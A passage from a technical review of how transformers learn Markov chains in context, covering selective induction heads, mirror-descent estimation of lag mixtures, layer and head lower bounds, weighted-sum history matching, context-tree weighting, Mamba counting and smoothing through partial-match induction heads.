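1. In the first layer, each position $i$ attends only to its candidate parents. The attention score for lag $k$ is $\log \pi(x_i \mid x_{i-k})$, which the layer can compute because its weights contain the logarithm of the kernel. The softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one,
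$$\gamma_i(k) = \frac{\pi(x_i\mid x_{i-k})}{\sum_{l}\pi(x_i\mid x_{i-l})},$$
where the sum runs over the candidate lags. The last row of the table above lists these shares for lag 2.
2. The second layer collects the shares from the whole prompt at the last position.
3. The third layer attends to the tokens that could be the parent of the next token, one for each candidate lag. For $N$ scored positions, its attention weight on lag $k$ is
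$$w_k \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \gamma_i(k)\Big).$$
The output weights then replace each token with its row of the kernel.

For large $\beta$, the third layer attends almost entirely to the lag with the largest average share. D'Angelo and colleagues call this mechanism a selective induction head. Unlike an ordinary induction head, it copies one possible parent of the next token, and the model's weights supply the transition probabilities.

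The second layer is harder to construct because the first layer stores each share in a coordinate that belongs to the parent's absolute position. For example, the lag-2 share of position 10 and the lag-1 share of position 9 both go into coordinate 8, so a head that averaged positions 9 and 10 would mix them. With candidate lags 1, 2 and 3, the construction avoids this by using three heads. From position 10, one head reads positions 10, 7 and 4, another reads 9 and 6, and the third reads 8 and 5.

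For $K$ consecutive lags the construction needs $K$ heads in this layer. Gaps between lags can save heads or waste them: two heads are enough for lags 1 and 3, but lags 1, 3 and 4 need four. A single head also works, but it sees only about one in $K$ of the transitions and needs a longer prompt for the same accuracy. (For any two lags, D'Angelo and colleagues found a different third layer that lets one head use all of them.)

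### Average shares and maximum likelihood

The circuit adds up shares, whereas the log-likelihood adds up log-probabilities. With two lags, if $r$ is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities at a position, the difference between the two shares is $\tanh(r/2)$. This is about $r/2$ when the evidence is weak, but it never exceeds 1. A token that is 1,000 times as likely under one lag as under the other adds 6.9 to the log-likelihood ratio, about three times as much as a token that is 9 times as likely. The same two tokens add 0.998 and 0.8 to the difference in shares, so the first counts only about 1.25 times as much as the second.

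The relation also shows that $\beta$ should be about $2N$ when each position provides only weak evidence, because the weights $w_k$ are then close to the posterior probabilities. In the example, where $N=4$, $\beta=8$ gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for lag 2, compared with the exact 3 to 1. D'Angelo and colleagues set $\beta=100$ in their construction, which gives odds of about 270,000 to 1. The circuit then puts nearly all its weight on one lag, so on short prompts it behaves like maximum likelihood rather than the Bayes-optimal predictor.

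On long prompts the circuit finds the true lag if that lag has the largest expected share. D'Angelo and colleagues prove a weak form of this condition, that no other lag has a larger expected share, for two lags and for independent candidate parents. They leave the general case open. When there are only two tokens, the weak form holds for any number of lags. Every candidate parent then has one of two rows, so the difference between the shares is a convex function of the ratio of those rows, and the weak form follows from Jensen's inequality.

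For larger vocabularies the evidence is numerical. D'Angelo and colleagues drew 1,000 random kernels on 10 tokens and tested 12 candidate lags between 1 and 28, so the average share is about 0.083. The true lag had the largest share in every case, and its lead over the runner-up was roughly 0.02 to 0.035.

### What training finds

No convergence theorem covers this task, so the evidence that training finds the circuit is experimental. D'Angelo and colleagues trained disentangled and standard three-layer transformers on sequences of 128 tokens over a vocabulary of five, with the candidate lag sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 3}. With enough heads, both kinds of model predicted about as well as the construction and the maximum likelihood predictor. On short prompts with two candidate lags, the trained models came closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

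Two-layer models failed on lags 1, 2 and 3 in all four combinations of one or three heads per layer. Models with four or five layers did no better than those with three. These results fit the construction, in which each of the three steps needs the output of the one before, but they don't prove that two layers are never enough. With five candidate lags, predictions improved as the number of second-layer heads rose from one to five, but six or seven heads brought no further gain.

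The attention maps of the first and third layers were nearly identical to the construction's. The second layer's map had a similar diagonal pattern but differed in detail, which would make sense if there are several ways to collect the shares without mixing them. With fewer heads than lags, trained models did better than the construction with one head. They must combine the shares more efficiently, but D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how. Standard transformers with 64-dimensional vectors also matched the best performance, although the construction gives each of the 128 positions its own coordinate.

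### A new lag for every token

In the selection task one lag governs the whole sequence. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, let the lag change from token to token. They use the mixture of transition distributions, a model that Adrian Raftery introduced in 1985. For each token, a hidden variable picks lag $g$ with probability $\lambda_g$, and the token then follows from the one $g$ steps back. Averaging over the hidden variable gives

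$$P(x_t = m \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{g=1}^{K} \lambda_g\, \pi(m \mid x_{t-g}).$$

The kernel $\pi$ again stays the same throughout training, but each sequence has its own weights $\lambda$, drawn from a flat Dirichlet prior, and the model must estimate them from the prompt. With five tokens and four lags, the mixture has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a full order-4 chain. Only the three free mixture weights change between sequences. D'Angelo and Flammarion think language models could plausibly work in a similar way, storing simple word-to-word statistics and using the prompt to decide which earlier words matter.

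The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the posterior mean of $\lambda$, which is found by adding 1 to the expected number of times each lag was used and then normalising. Computing that expectation directly means summing over every possible sequence of hidden lags. There are 16 such sequences for the six-token prompt, but $4^{60}$ for a 64-token prompt with four lags. D'Angelo and Flammarion therefore approximated the posterior mean by random sampling to get a benchmark.

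### One step of mirror descent

A cheaper approach is to start from equal weights and move them towards a higher likelihood. An ordinary gradient step could make a weight negative. Mirror descent prevents this by penalising the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones, so that the update multiplies each weight by a positive factor and renormalises:

$$\lambda_g^{\text{new}} \propto \lambda_g\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \lambda_g}\Big),$$

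where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the prompt and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When all weights are equal, the derivative is $K\sum_i\gamma_i(g)$, with the same shares $\gamma_i(g)$ as before. In this model $\gamma_i(g)$ is the posterior probability that lag $g$ produced token $i$, given equal prior weights. One step therefore gives

$$\hat\lambda_g \propto \exp\Big(\eta K \sum_i \gamma_i(g)\Big),$$

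which is the selective induction head's formula with $\beta=\eta KN$. The same calculation thus solves both tasks. A large $\beta$ picks out one lag, and a moderate one estimates a mixture.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that if the evidence is weak, one step with $\eta=1/(K+1)$ agrees to first order with the posterior mean. The theorem approximates the log-likelihood by a linear function. For the prompt B A B B A B, the estimates compare as follows:

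| Estimate | Weight of lag 2 | Probability that B is next |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| One mirror-descent step, $\eta=1/3$ | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| Two steps, $\eta=1/3$ | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.833 | 0.400 |

One step comes very close to the posterior mean, and a second step of the same size overshoots. Further steps lead to the maximum likelihood estimate, which does not use the prior and overfits the four transitions.

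D'Angelo and Flammarion implement the single step with a three-layer transformer that has only one head per layer. Its first layer is the same as in the selective induction head, except that it stores the shares by relative position. The share of lag $g$ always goes into coordinate $g$, so one second-layer head can average all positions without mixing different lags. The earlier construction therefore needs extra heads only because it stores shares by absolute position.

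### Longer prompts and deeper models

The first-order theorem applies only when the evidence is weak. The sum of the shares grows with the prompt, so at a fixed learning rate the softmax would eventually put all the weight on one lag, even when the true model is a mixture of lags. D'Angelo and Flammarion bound the curvature of the log-likelihood at equal weights by $NK^2$, which suggests a learning rate that shrinks as $1/N$. The construction's second layer provides this scaling automatically because it averages the shares instead of adding them.

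But a single step then has a bias that more data can't remove. For the example kernel, suppose $\beta$ is tuned so that the estimate on long prompts is correct when the true weight of lag 2 is 0.75. The estimate then converges to 0.33 when the true weight is 0.25, and to 0.23 when it is zero. The posterior mean converges to the true weight in each case.

D'Angelo and Flammarion found the same limitation in trained three-layer models. They trained disentangled and standard transformers with one head per layer, using a vocabulary of five tokens, three to five lags, and prompts of 64 to 1,984 tokens. Both kinds matched the one-step estimator, which was close to the Bayes-optimal predictor on short prompts but fell behind it on long ones. After a softmax, the first layer's attention matrix closely resembled the true kernel.

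D'Angelo and Flammarion chose the training setup to suit the construction. Its output is already a weighted average of probabilities, which a final softmax would distort, as in the circuit of Wei and colleagues. They therefore removed the softmax and trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. They also scored only the last prediction, because the circuit has a single $\beta$ for all positions, while the best value depends on how many tokens come before. Scoring every position would require a compromise value of $\beta$. The results therefore don't show how well a model trained on one prompt length would work on another.

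Extra depth helped on the mixture task but not on the selection task. Five-layer models predicted about as well as two steps of mirror descent with a tuned learning rate. On long prompts the three training runs varied, and some did slightly better than two steps. Similar predictions don't establish that the models perform two steps internally, and D'Angelo and Flammarion don't claim that they do. Stacking the construction twice would take six layers, so a five-layer model that performs two steps must reuse some intermediate results.

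In the researchers' own calculations, a few steps came much closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor than one step did on long prompts, and stopping early worked better than continuing to the maximum likelihood estimate. They suggest that early stopping acts like a reward for evenly spread weights. (Their formula has the sign of this term reversed and would reward concentrated weights.)

### What a mixture cannot express

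The mixture model is easy to estimate because changing one parent shifts the next token's probabilities by the same amount whatever the other parents are. Kernel A from the section on fixed distances has this property because it is a mixture, with weight 0.75 on lag 1 and 0.25 on lag 2, that copies the chosen parent with probability 0.9. Kernel B lacks the property because its next token depends on whether the two parents differ. The closest mixture to Kernel B is a fair coin, which loses 0.53 bits per prediction.

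Parents in a mixture can't reinforce each other either. If each of two parents is copied with probability 0.9 and both hold a 1, the next token is 1 with probability 0.9, the same as with one parent alone. If the parents instead provided independent evidence and the starting odds were even, the odds of a 1 would be 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

Sharing one kernel also rules out some cases in which the parents don't interact. For example, the next token can't tend to copy the parent at lag 1 and to differ from the parent at lag 2, because both lags use the same kernel and the weights can't be negative.

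An estimator that counts how often each token follows each complete history has none of these restrictions. But with five tokens and four lags, even the longest prompts in the experiments contain only about three observations of each history.

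## Long and variable memory: how many layers and heads suffice

Counting complete histories works for any kernel, however the parents interact, but it requires the network to match $k$ tokens at once for a chain of order $k$. The number of layers and heads needed depends largely on what the network computes between its attention layers.

### Why one layer is not enough

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a lower bound that applies even at order 1. The task is to return the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits per number can do this on prompts of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can do it with constant $h$ and $m$ and about $\log n$ bits per number.

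The proof turns the transformer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of bits, say 0, 1, 1, 0, and Bob has an index, say 3. Bob wants to know the bit at that index, but only Alice may send a message. Since she doesn't know the index, she has to send as many bits as her list contains. Now write her bits into every second position of a prompt. Bob fills the other positions with 0, except for a question mark just before the third bit and another at the end:

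0 **0** 0 **1** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

The correct output after the final question mark is 1, the bit Bob wants. In a single layer, each head outputs a weighted average over the prompt, and Alice can compute her share of that average without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends him $m$ averaged coordinates and one total weight, and Bob adds his own share to get the answer. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $n$, this message would be too short to contain the list. The question mark occurs only once before the end, so the count estimator gives the same answer and the bound also applies to it.

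Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give a bound with explicit constants. With $H$ heads, vectors of length $d$ and prompts of length $T$, a one-layer transformer that computes the count estimator to within $1/(3T)$ must satisfy

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3 .$$

The bound is stated for order 3, but the prompts in its proof need histories of only two tokens. The bound also holds for transformers with feed-forward layers and normalisation.

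These bounds matter mainly for very long prompts. They don't rule out a one-head model with 64-dimensional vectors and 16-bit numbers until the prompt exceeds about 3,200 tokens, so they don't explain why one-layer models failed in experiments with prompts of 100 tokens. A likelier reason is that these models would have had to pack much of the prompt into the digits of a few numbers, a solution they are unlikely to learn in training. With unlimited precision, the argument gives no bound. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type can't show that a given number of heads is too few at every width and precision.

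The argument does not extend to a second layer because the first has already mixed Alice's tokens with Bob's, so she can no longer compute her share alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that no similar protocol can work for two layers in general. For any division of the tokens between Alice and Bob, some small two-layer transformer can check whether their two halves are identical, but Alice and Bob would need a long exchange of messages to do the same.

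### More heads or more layers

The most direct design for an order-$k$ chain has two layers, with $k$ heads in the first, one for each lag. Nichani and colleagues used this design for tokens with several parents. Each copied token needs its own coordinates, so the vectors get longer as the order grows. In the version by Rajaraman and colleagues, the vectors have $(k+2)S+k+1$ coordinates for $S$ possible tokens.

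Extra layers can replace the extra heads. Suppose $k=7$, so that each position needs its own token and the seven before it. The first layer brings in the vector from one position back, which gives every position a window of two tokens. The second layer brings in the vector from two positions back, for a window of four, and the third from four positions back, for a window of eight. A fourth layer then matches histories. In general, this construction takes $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil+1$ layers with one head each. The published theorem has one layer fewer because it leaves out the matching layer. At $k=1$ it would give a single layer, which contradicts the lower bound above. The vectors still need separate coordinates for every token in the window.

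### A history in one weighted sum

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid both costs by storing the whole history in a single weighted sum. If $x_n$ is the one-hot vector of the token at position $n$, one head can compute

$$v_n = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{k}3^{\,i-1}x_{n-i}, \qquad C=\frac{3^k-1}{2}.$$

The oldest token has the largest weight, and different histories give different sums, just as different digits give different numbers. To predict the next token, the network must compare these sums with the history at the end of the prompt, which also includes the current token:

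$$u_n = \frac1C\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}3^{\,i}x_{n-i}.$$

The construction has three layers with one head each. The first computes $u_n$, the second computes $v_n$, and the third attends to the positions $i$ where $v_i$ points in the same direction as $u_T$. Vectors with $6S+3$ coordinates are enough for a Markov chain of any order.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* first moves the computation of $u_n$ to a second head in the first layer, which leaves two layers. It then removes that head, because the feed-forward layers can compute $u_n$ from $v_n$ by dropping the oldest token, shifting the others back by one place and adding the current token.

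Take $k=2$, the tokens A, B and C, and the prompt A B C A B A C A B. The sum puts weight 3/4 on the older token of a history and 1/4 on the newer one. At position 9, the two previous tokens are C and A, so $v_9=(\tfrac14,0,\tfrac34)$ in the order A, B, C. The network converts it to $u_9$ as follows:

1. A feed-forward layer subtracts 1/4 from every coordinate and replaces negative values with zero. This leaves $(0,0,\tfrac12)$. Only the oldest token can survive this step, because its weight exceeds the combined weight of all newer tokens.
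2. Normalisation rescales the result to length 1, which gives $(0,0,1)$, the vector for C.
3. The next feed-forward layer combines this vector with $v_9$ and the current token B:

$$u_9=\tfrac14 x_9+3v_9-\tfrac94 x_7=(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,0).$$

This is the code for an older A and a newer B. (The published formula divides the coefficient of $v_n$ by $C$, but $v_n$ already includes that division.) The second attention layer then compares $u_9$ with the sum at every position that has a full history, using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

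| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| History (older, newer) | A B | B C | C A | A B | B A | A C | C A |
| Similarity to $u_9$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Positions 3 and 6 match exactly, so the count estimator gives C and A a probability of 1/2 each. If the attention layer multiplies the similarities by 50, these two positions receive 99.7% of the attention.

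Normalisation is essential because without it the score would be the dot product of the two vectors, which is 0.625 for an exact match but 0.75 for the history A A, so the head would attend more to the wrong history. After normalisation, the exact match scores 1 and A A scores 0.95. The coordinates of every sum add up to one, so two different sums never point in the same direction.

### The price in precision

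The vectors stay the same size as $k$ grows because each number in them holds more information. The hardest histories to tell apart differ only in the newest token, which has the smallest weight. If one history is all A and the other has a B in the newest place, their similarity falls short of a perfect match by about $2/9^k$. At order 8, this gap is about $5\times10^{-8}$, slightly less than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. Making a match count 100 times as much as this near miss would require multiplying the similarities by about 100 million.

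*What One Cannot, Two Can* states that on the order of $\log T+k$ bits per parameter are enough for an error of order $1/T$. The designs that copy every token separately need only about $\log T$ bits, because each mismatch lowers their score by the same amount whatever the chain's order $k$.

| Design | Layers | Heads in first layer | Vector length | Length for $k=8$, $S=3$ | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
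| One head per lag | 2 | $k$ | $(k+2)S+k+1$ | 39 | order $\log T$ |
| Doubling windows | $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil+1$ | 1 | at most $2k(S+1)+S$ | at most 67 | order $\log T$ |
| Weighted sums, separate layers | 3 | 1 | $6S+3$ | 21 | order $\log T+k$ |
| Weighted sums, separate heads | 2 | 2 | $6S+3$ | 21 | order $\log T+k$ |
| Weighted sum with decoding | 2 | 1 | $6S+3$ | 21 | order $\log T+k$ |

### What training finds at higher orders

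All of these designs have weights set by hand. Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer on random chains of different orders. With enough training, two layers learned chains up to order 4, and three layers reached low loss at order 8, the highest order tested. Edelman and colleagues had earlier found that single-head models did no better than the bigram predictor.

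The feed-forward layers and normalisation probably account for much of this success. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a limit for attention-only transformers in which every layer but the last attends purely by position. With $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$ and $L$ layers, an exact match can be the unique maximum of the last layer's score only if

$$(H_1+1)(H_2+1)\cdots(H_{L-1}+1) > k-2 .$$

In a two-layer model, each vector entering the last layer holds the token itself and one fixed mixture of earlier tokens per first-layer head. The last layer can compare histories only through these $H_1+1$ combinations, too few to check $k$ tokens independently. With one head per layer, two layers therefore fail from order 4 and three layers from order 6, although the trained models went beyond both limits.

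This doesn't prove that they use weighted sums. The limit concerns a perfect matching score, and an imperfect one might still predict well. Rajaraman and colleagues also observed that at higher orders, the attention patterns depended somewhat on the tokens, whereas the theorem assumes they don't. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence from a two-layer, single-head transformer trained on chains of order 3. The first layer's attention rose from lag 1 to lag 3 and was zero at longer lags, as in the construction, where the three weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. The second layer's attention closely resembled the ideal matching pattern. Attention maps can't show whether the feed-forward layers decode the sum as the construction does.

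The paper's gradient descent theorem covers only first-order chains. It gives the same slowly shrinking bound on the excess loss as the single-parent theorem of Nichani and colleagues. At order 1, the weighted sum has a single term and $u_n$ is just the current token, which the network passes forward unchanged, so the feed-forward layers have nothing to decode. The theorem therefore does not address the part of the construction that makes higher orders possible. For higher orders, the paper gives only a perturbative analysis of the version with two heads in the first layer.

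### Histories of varying length

A chain of order 5 over three tokens has 243 histories, but many of them may share the same row of the transition kernel. In a variable-order chain, the recent tokens determine how many past tokens the next one depends on. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) represents such a chain as a tree whose branches follow the history backwards from the newest token. Each node is either a leaf, which holds a row of the kernel, or has one child for each possible token.

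For example, the next token may depend only on the current token if that is B or C, but on the last two tokens if the current one is A. The tree then has five rows, for the endings B, C, AA, BA and CA, whereas a full order-2 kernel has nine. A predictor that doesn't know the tree has to infer both the tree and its rows from the prompt.

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning…*, compare transformers with context-tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression. It is Bayes-optimal if each node stops with a fixed probability $\lambda$, up to a maximum depth $D$, and each row has a Dirichlet prior. Let $s_l$ be the last $l$ tokens of the prompt. The researchers show that the optimal prediction is a weighted average of smoothed count estimates, one for each history length:

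$$P(m)=\sum_{l=0}^{D}\omega_l\,\frac{N_{s_l}(m)+\alpha}{N_{s_l}+S\alpha}.$$

The weight $\omega_l$ is the posterior probability that the tree stops at length $l$. For $l$ below $D$, the weights satisfy

$$\frac{\omega_l}{\omega_{l-1}}=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{P_e(s_l)}{P_e(s_{l-1})}\prod_{\text{siblings } s'}P_w(s') .$$

Here $P_e(s)$ is the probability of all the tokens that followed $s$ if $s$ has a single row, and $P_w(s)$ is the same probability averaged over all the ways the tree might branch further at $s$. The siblings are the other children of $s_{l-1}$. At $l=D$ the right-hand side has an extra factor of $1/\lambda$.

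With two tokens, $D=1$, $\lambda=\alpha=\tfrac12$ and the prompt A B A B A B A, the algorithm compares two possibilities, that the tokens are independent draws or that each depends on the previous one. After the first token, the probability of the rest is 0.0049 under independence. If the tree branches, the three B's that followed A have probability 0.3125, and so do the three A's that followed B. The product is 0.098, which is 20 times as large, so the weights are 20/21 for length 1 and 1/21 for length 0. The estimated probability that B comes next is 0.875 for length 1 and 0.5 for length 0, and the weighted average is 6/7, or about 0.86.

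The next token's row depends only on what followed A, but the tokens that followed B provide half the evidence for using that row. An induction head doesn't collect that half because it attends only to positions that match the current history.

### From context trees to layers

Zhou and colleagues construct a transformer with $D+2$ layers that runs this algorithm. The first layer copies the last $D$ tokens to each position, and the second has one matching head for each history length. The remaining $D$ layers compute the weights one level of the tree at a time, by collecting the evidence of siblings from other positions in the prompt.

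Attention returns frequencies, but the weights depend strongly on counts. If B followed A every time, the frequency is 1 whether that happened three times or 300 times. The construction recovers the counts by also recording which tokens came *before* each match. For example, if 30% of the first 1,000 tokens are A, and B came before 10% of those, the history BA occurred about 30 times. A feed-forward layer multiplies these fractions and computes the probabilities $P_e$.

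In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues used three tokens, $D=5$, $\lambda=0.15$, $\alpha=0.5$ and prompts of 1,536 tokens. The models had eight heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. The training data came from 20,000 random trees and the test data from 8,192 new ones. With these settings, a tree has about 118 rows on average, roughly half of the 243 in a full order-5 kernel.

One-layer models did only slightly better than the unigram predictor. Models with two or more layers stayed close to the optimal algorithm throughout the prompt. Further layers helped little, and the benefit levelled off at about four layers. The exact construction has seven layers at this depth, so the trained models must approximate the weights with fewer layers or compute them differently.

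To find out how two layers could be enough, the researchers built the first two attention layers by hand and trained only the feed-forward and output layers after them. This hybrid performed much like an ordinary two-layer transformer. Performance declined slightly as they removed count information. The hybrid has the counts along the current history but not the full evidence of siblings, so these counts seem to be enough to approximate the weights well.

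Two-layer models with one head per layer, among the smallest designs for fixed orders, performed badly on this task. Attention-only networks fell considerably short of both the optimal algorithm and a full four-layer transformer. A single matching head can match only one history length at a time, while the optimal prediction may combine all six. The attention maps of trained models fit this explanation, since several heads each matched a different length. One of them attended exactly to the positions whose last three tokens agreed with the current ones.

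These results about variable-order chains concern constructions and experiments. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent provably reaches either of their constructions.

### One layer with a convolution

Mamba is a sequence model that processes tokens one at a time and stores what it has seen in a matrix of fixed size, the state. In simplified form, it updates the state $H_t$ and reads from it as follows:

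$$H_t=a_tH_{t-1}+\tilde x_t b_t^\top,\qquad y_t=H_tc_t .$$

The vectors $\tilde x_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from a convolution, which is a weighted combination of the last few tokens. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) finds that the convolution lets a single layer implement the count estimator with a constant added to each count.

If $a_t=1$, the state is a running total. If $\tilde x_t$ also encodes the current token and $b_t$ the $k$ tokens before it, each step adds one to an entry in a table of transition counts, and $c_t$ selects the row for the current history. In trained models, $a_t$ was close to 1. With $a_t=0.99$, old observations would fade, and the table would reflect only about the last 100 tokens.

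The convolution has to cover $k+1$ tokens to include each token together with its complete history. Without convolution, the state could only count single tokens. The sequences 1 1 0 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 would produce the same state, since both contain three 0s and two 1s and end in 0. But 0 was followed by 0 twice in the first and by 1 twice in the second, so with one added to each count, the correct probabilities that the next token is 1 are 1/4 and 3/4. *From Markov to Laplace* uses a pair of sequences with these same two estimates to show how a model can have identical states for sequences that require different predictions.

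This is consistent with the lower bound for one-layer transformers. The convolution combines neighbouring tokens before the model adds them up, so Alice could not compute her share of the state without Bob's tokens. The convolution does the job of a transformer's first attention layer. A transformer that received each token together with its predecessor could also count first-order transitions in one layer.

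The two architectures differ more in memory. Mamba needs a table of $S^{k+1}$ entries to hold separate counts for every history, or 19,683 entries for a three-token vocabulary at order 8. A transformer needs no such table because it keeps the whole prompt and searches it for the one history it needs.

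## Rare histories: smoothing and the Bayes-optimal prediction

A circuit that finds every earlier occurrence of the current history has little to count if that history has occurred only once or twice. Language modelers faced this problem long before transformers. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a training text in which "party on" appears 20 times but "Tuesday" never follows it. Counting then gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero, which is clearly too low. A word that followed "party on" once gets 1/20, which is usually far too high because the word probably appeared there by chance. Smoothing methods correct such errors by moving probability from observed tokens to unobserved ones.

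The add-constant rule is the simplest smoothing method, and it is Bayes-optimal when the rows of the kernel are independent Dirichlet draws. *From Markov to Laplace* adds that the rule is asymptotically minimax optimal, which means that on long prompts its worst-case excess loss is about as low as any predictor can achieve. But it performed poorly when Chen and Goodman tested the main smoothing methods on news articles and other English texts in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. One reason is that if neither "the" nor "thou" has followed "burnish", the rule gives both the same probability, although "the" is much more common. A better estimate for a rare history borrows from shorter histories, which recur more often. The right kind of smoothing therefore depends on how the rows are related, and a transformer has to learn this from its training sequences.

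### Counting partial matches

D'Angelo and colleagues show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction head can smooth without extra parts. For a chain of order $k$, they use Nichani and colleagues' construction for several parents, in which each token that matches the current history adds $\beta$ to a position's attention score. This circuit approaches exact counting as $\beta$ grows, and D'Angelo and colleagues examine what it computes when $\beta$ stays moderate.

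Let $n_i$ be the number of matching tokens in the history before position $i$. The softmax gives position $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\beta n_i}$, and the head averages the tokens with these weights:

$$f(m) = \frac{\sum_i e^{\beta n_i}\,\mathbf 1[x_i=m]}{\sum_i e^{\beta n_i}} .$$

Each additional match multiplies a position's weight by $e^\beta$. Suppose $k=2$, $\beta=2$, and the prompt contains the following positions:

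| Matching tokens | Positions | Positions that hold A | Weight of each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | $e^4\approx54.6$ |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | $e^2\approx7.4$ |
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

The probability of A is then

$$\frac{2e^4+4e^2+8}{2e^4+10e^2+20}\approx 0.72 .$$

With a very large $\beta$, only the two exact matches matter, and the prediction is 1. With $\beta=0$, every position has the same weight, so the prediction is the unigram frequency, 14/32, or about 0.44.

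### A mixture of short and long histories

The same prediction is also a mixture of count estimators. Write $\gamma = e^\beta-1$. A position with $n$ matches has weight $(1+\gamma)^n$, and expanding this product gives one term $\gamma^{|M|}$ for every subset $M$ of the matching lags. Collecting the terms by subset gives

$$f(m)=\frac{\sum_M \gamma^{|M|}K_M(m)}{\sum_M \gamma^{|M|}K_M},$$

where $K_M(m)$ counts how often $m$ followed a history that agrees with the current one at least on the lags in $M$, and $K_M$ is its total over all $m$. For the example, this means:

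| Tokens of the history used | Observations | Share of A | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| One | 14 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The 14 observations in the middle row include each exact match twice, once for each of its two tokens.

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a standard method from speech recognition, mixes estimates in a similar way. For order 2, it takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and unigram estimates. It drops the oldest tokens first, whereas the induction head also uses matches on the older token alone. A precedent for this is what Goodman calls skipping models, which leave out nearby words and condition on words further back. Goodman expects a skipping model to be worse than a standard model on its own, but notes that adding it to a standard model improves the result.

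D'Angelo and colleagues add that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing fixes its mixing weights globally, while the transformer's weights depend on the counts in the prompt. This contrast applies only to the simplest version of the method. Chen and Goodman describe a version that groups histories by frequency and fits separate weights for each group, so the estimates for frequent histories can give more weight to their own counts.

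Katz back-off uses a slightly reduced count when a token has already followed the full history, and a rescaled estimate from the next shorter history only when it has not. D'Angelo and colleagues see the induction head as a soft version of this rule, because the head uses shorter histories when the full history has no match. The comparison works for histories that have never occurred, but once a history has occurred, Katz back-off still reserves some probability for tokens that have not followed it, while a head with a very large $\beta$ gives those tokens none. Goodman reports that pure back-off handles counts of one or two poorly, because it relies on them and ignores the shorter histories. Methods that always combine the full and shorter histories usually do better.

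The mixture has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on proportions and not on absolute counts. If the example prompt were ten times as long with the same proportions, it would contain 20 exact matches, all followed by A, and the prediction would still be 0.72. With five possible tokens, adding one to each count gives 0.43 after two matches and 0.84 after 20. To keep up, $\beta$ must grow with the prompt. For independent rows with Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ and a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, D'Angelo and colleagues derive the approximation

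$$\beta \approx \ln\!\left(1+\frac{S}{\big(1+\frac{\alpha S^{k+1}}{T-k-1}\big)^{1/k}-1}\right).$$

This value gives the shorter histories about as much influence, on average, as the constants in the Bayes-optimal rule. For a vocabulary of five tokens, order 2 and $\alpha=1$, it is 2.0 for a 64-token prompt and 4.4 for a 1,024-token prompt. The derivation is rough because it treats all histories as equally common and positions as independent.

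Partial matches help even when the rows are independent, although they then provide no information about the current row. They help because they come from many unrelated rows, so the tokens that follow them are, taken together, spread fairly evenly over the vocabulary. Including these tokens has much the same effect as adding a constant to each count.

### The start-of-sequence token

Many transformers use a special token at the start of every prompt. D'Angelo and colleagues represent it by the average of all token vectors, so it matches every history equally well and adds equal weight to every possible next token. If its attention score is $\kappa = k\beta+\ln(\alpha S)$, the start token weighs as much as $\alpha S$ exact matches. As $\beta$ grows, the relative weight of partial matches goes to zero and the prediction approaches the add-constant rule with constant $\alpha$.

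For the two exact matches in the example, with five tokens and $\alpha=1$, the start token receives 5/7 of the attention and A gets a probability of 3/7. After 100 exact matches, the start token's share is below 5%. A single setting works for every prompt length because the difference between $\kappa$ and $k\beta$ doesn't depend on $T$. Later layers can also infer the number of matches from the start token's share.

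### Experiments with two priors

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both mechanisms on chains of order 2 over five tokens. They compared three models: the construction with all weights fixed except $\beta$, a disentangled transformer with all weights trainable, and a standard two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, a feed-forward layer and normalisation. They measured the KL divergence between the prediction and the true row.

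With independent rows and no start token, a $\beta$ of 100 reproduced exact counting, which did badly on short prompts. Letting $\beta$ grow according to the formula brought the predictions close to the Bayes-optimal ones. The trained transformers reached similar accuracy, and their attention covered partial matches as well as exact ones. With a start token, they again came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, but attended mainly to exact matches and the start token. The trained disentangled model without a start token began with exact copying heads in its first layer, so that run provides evidence about how the second layer learns to match, but not about how the first layer learns to copy.

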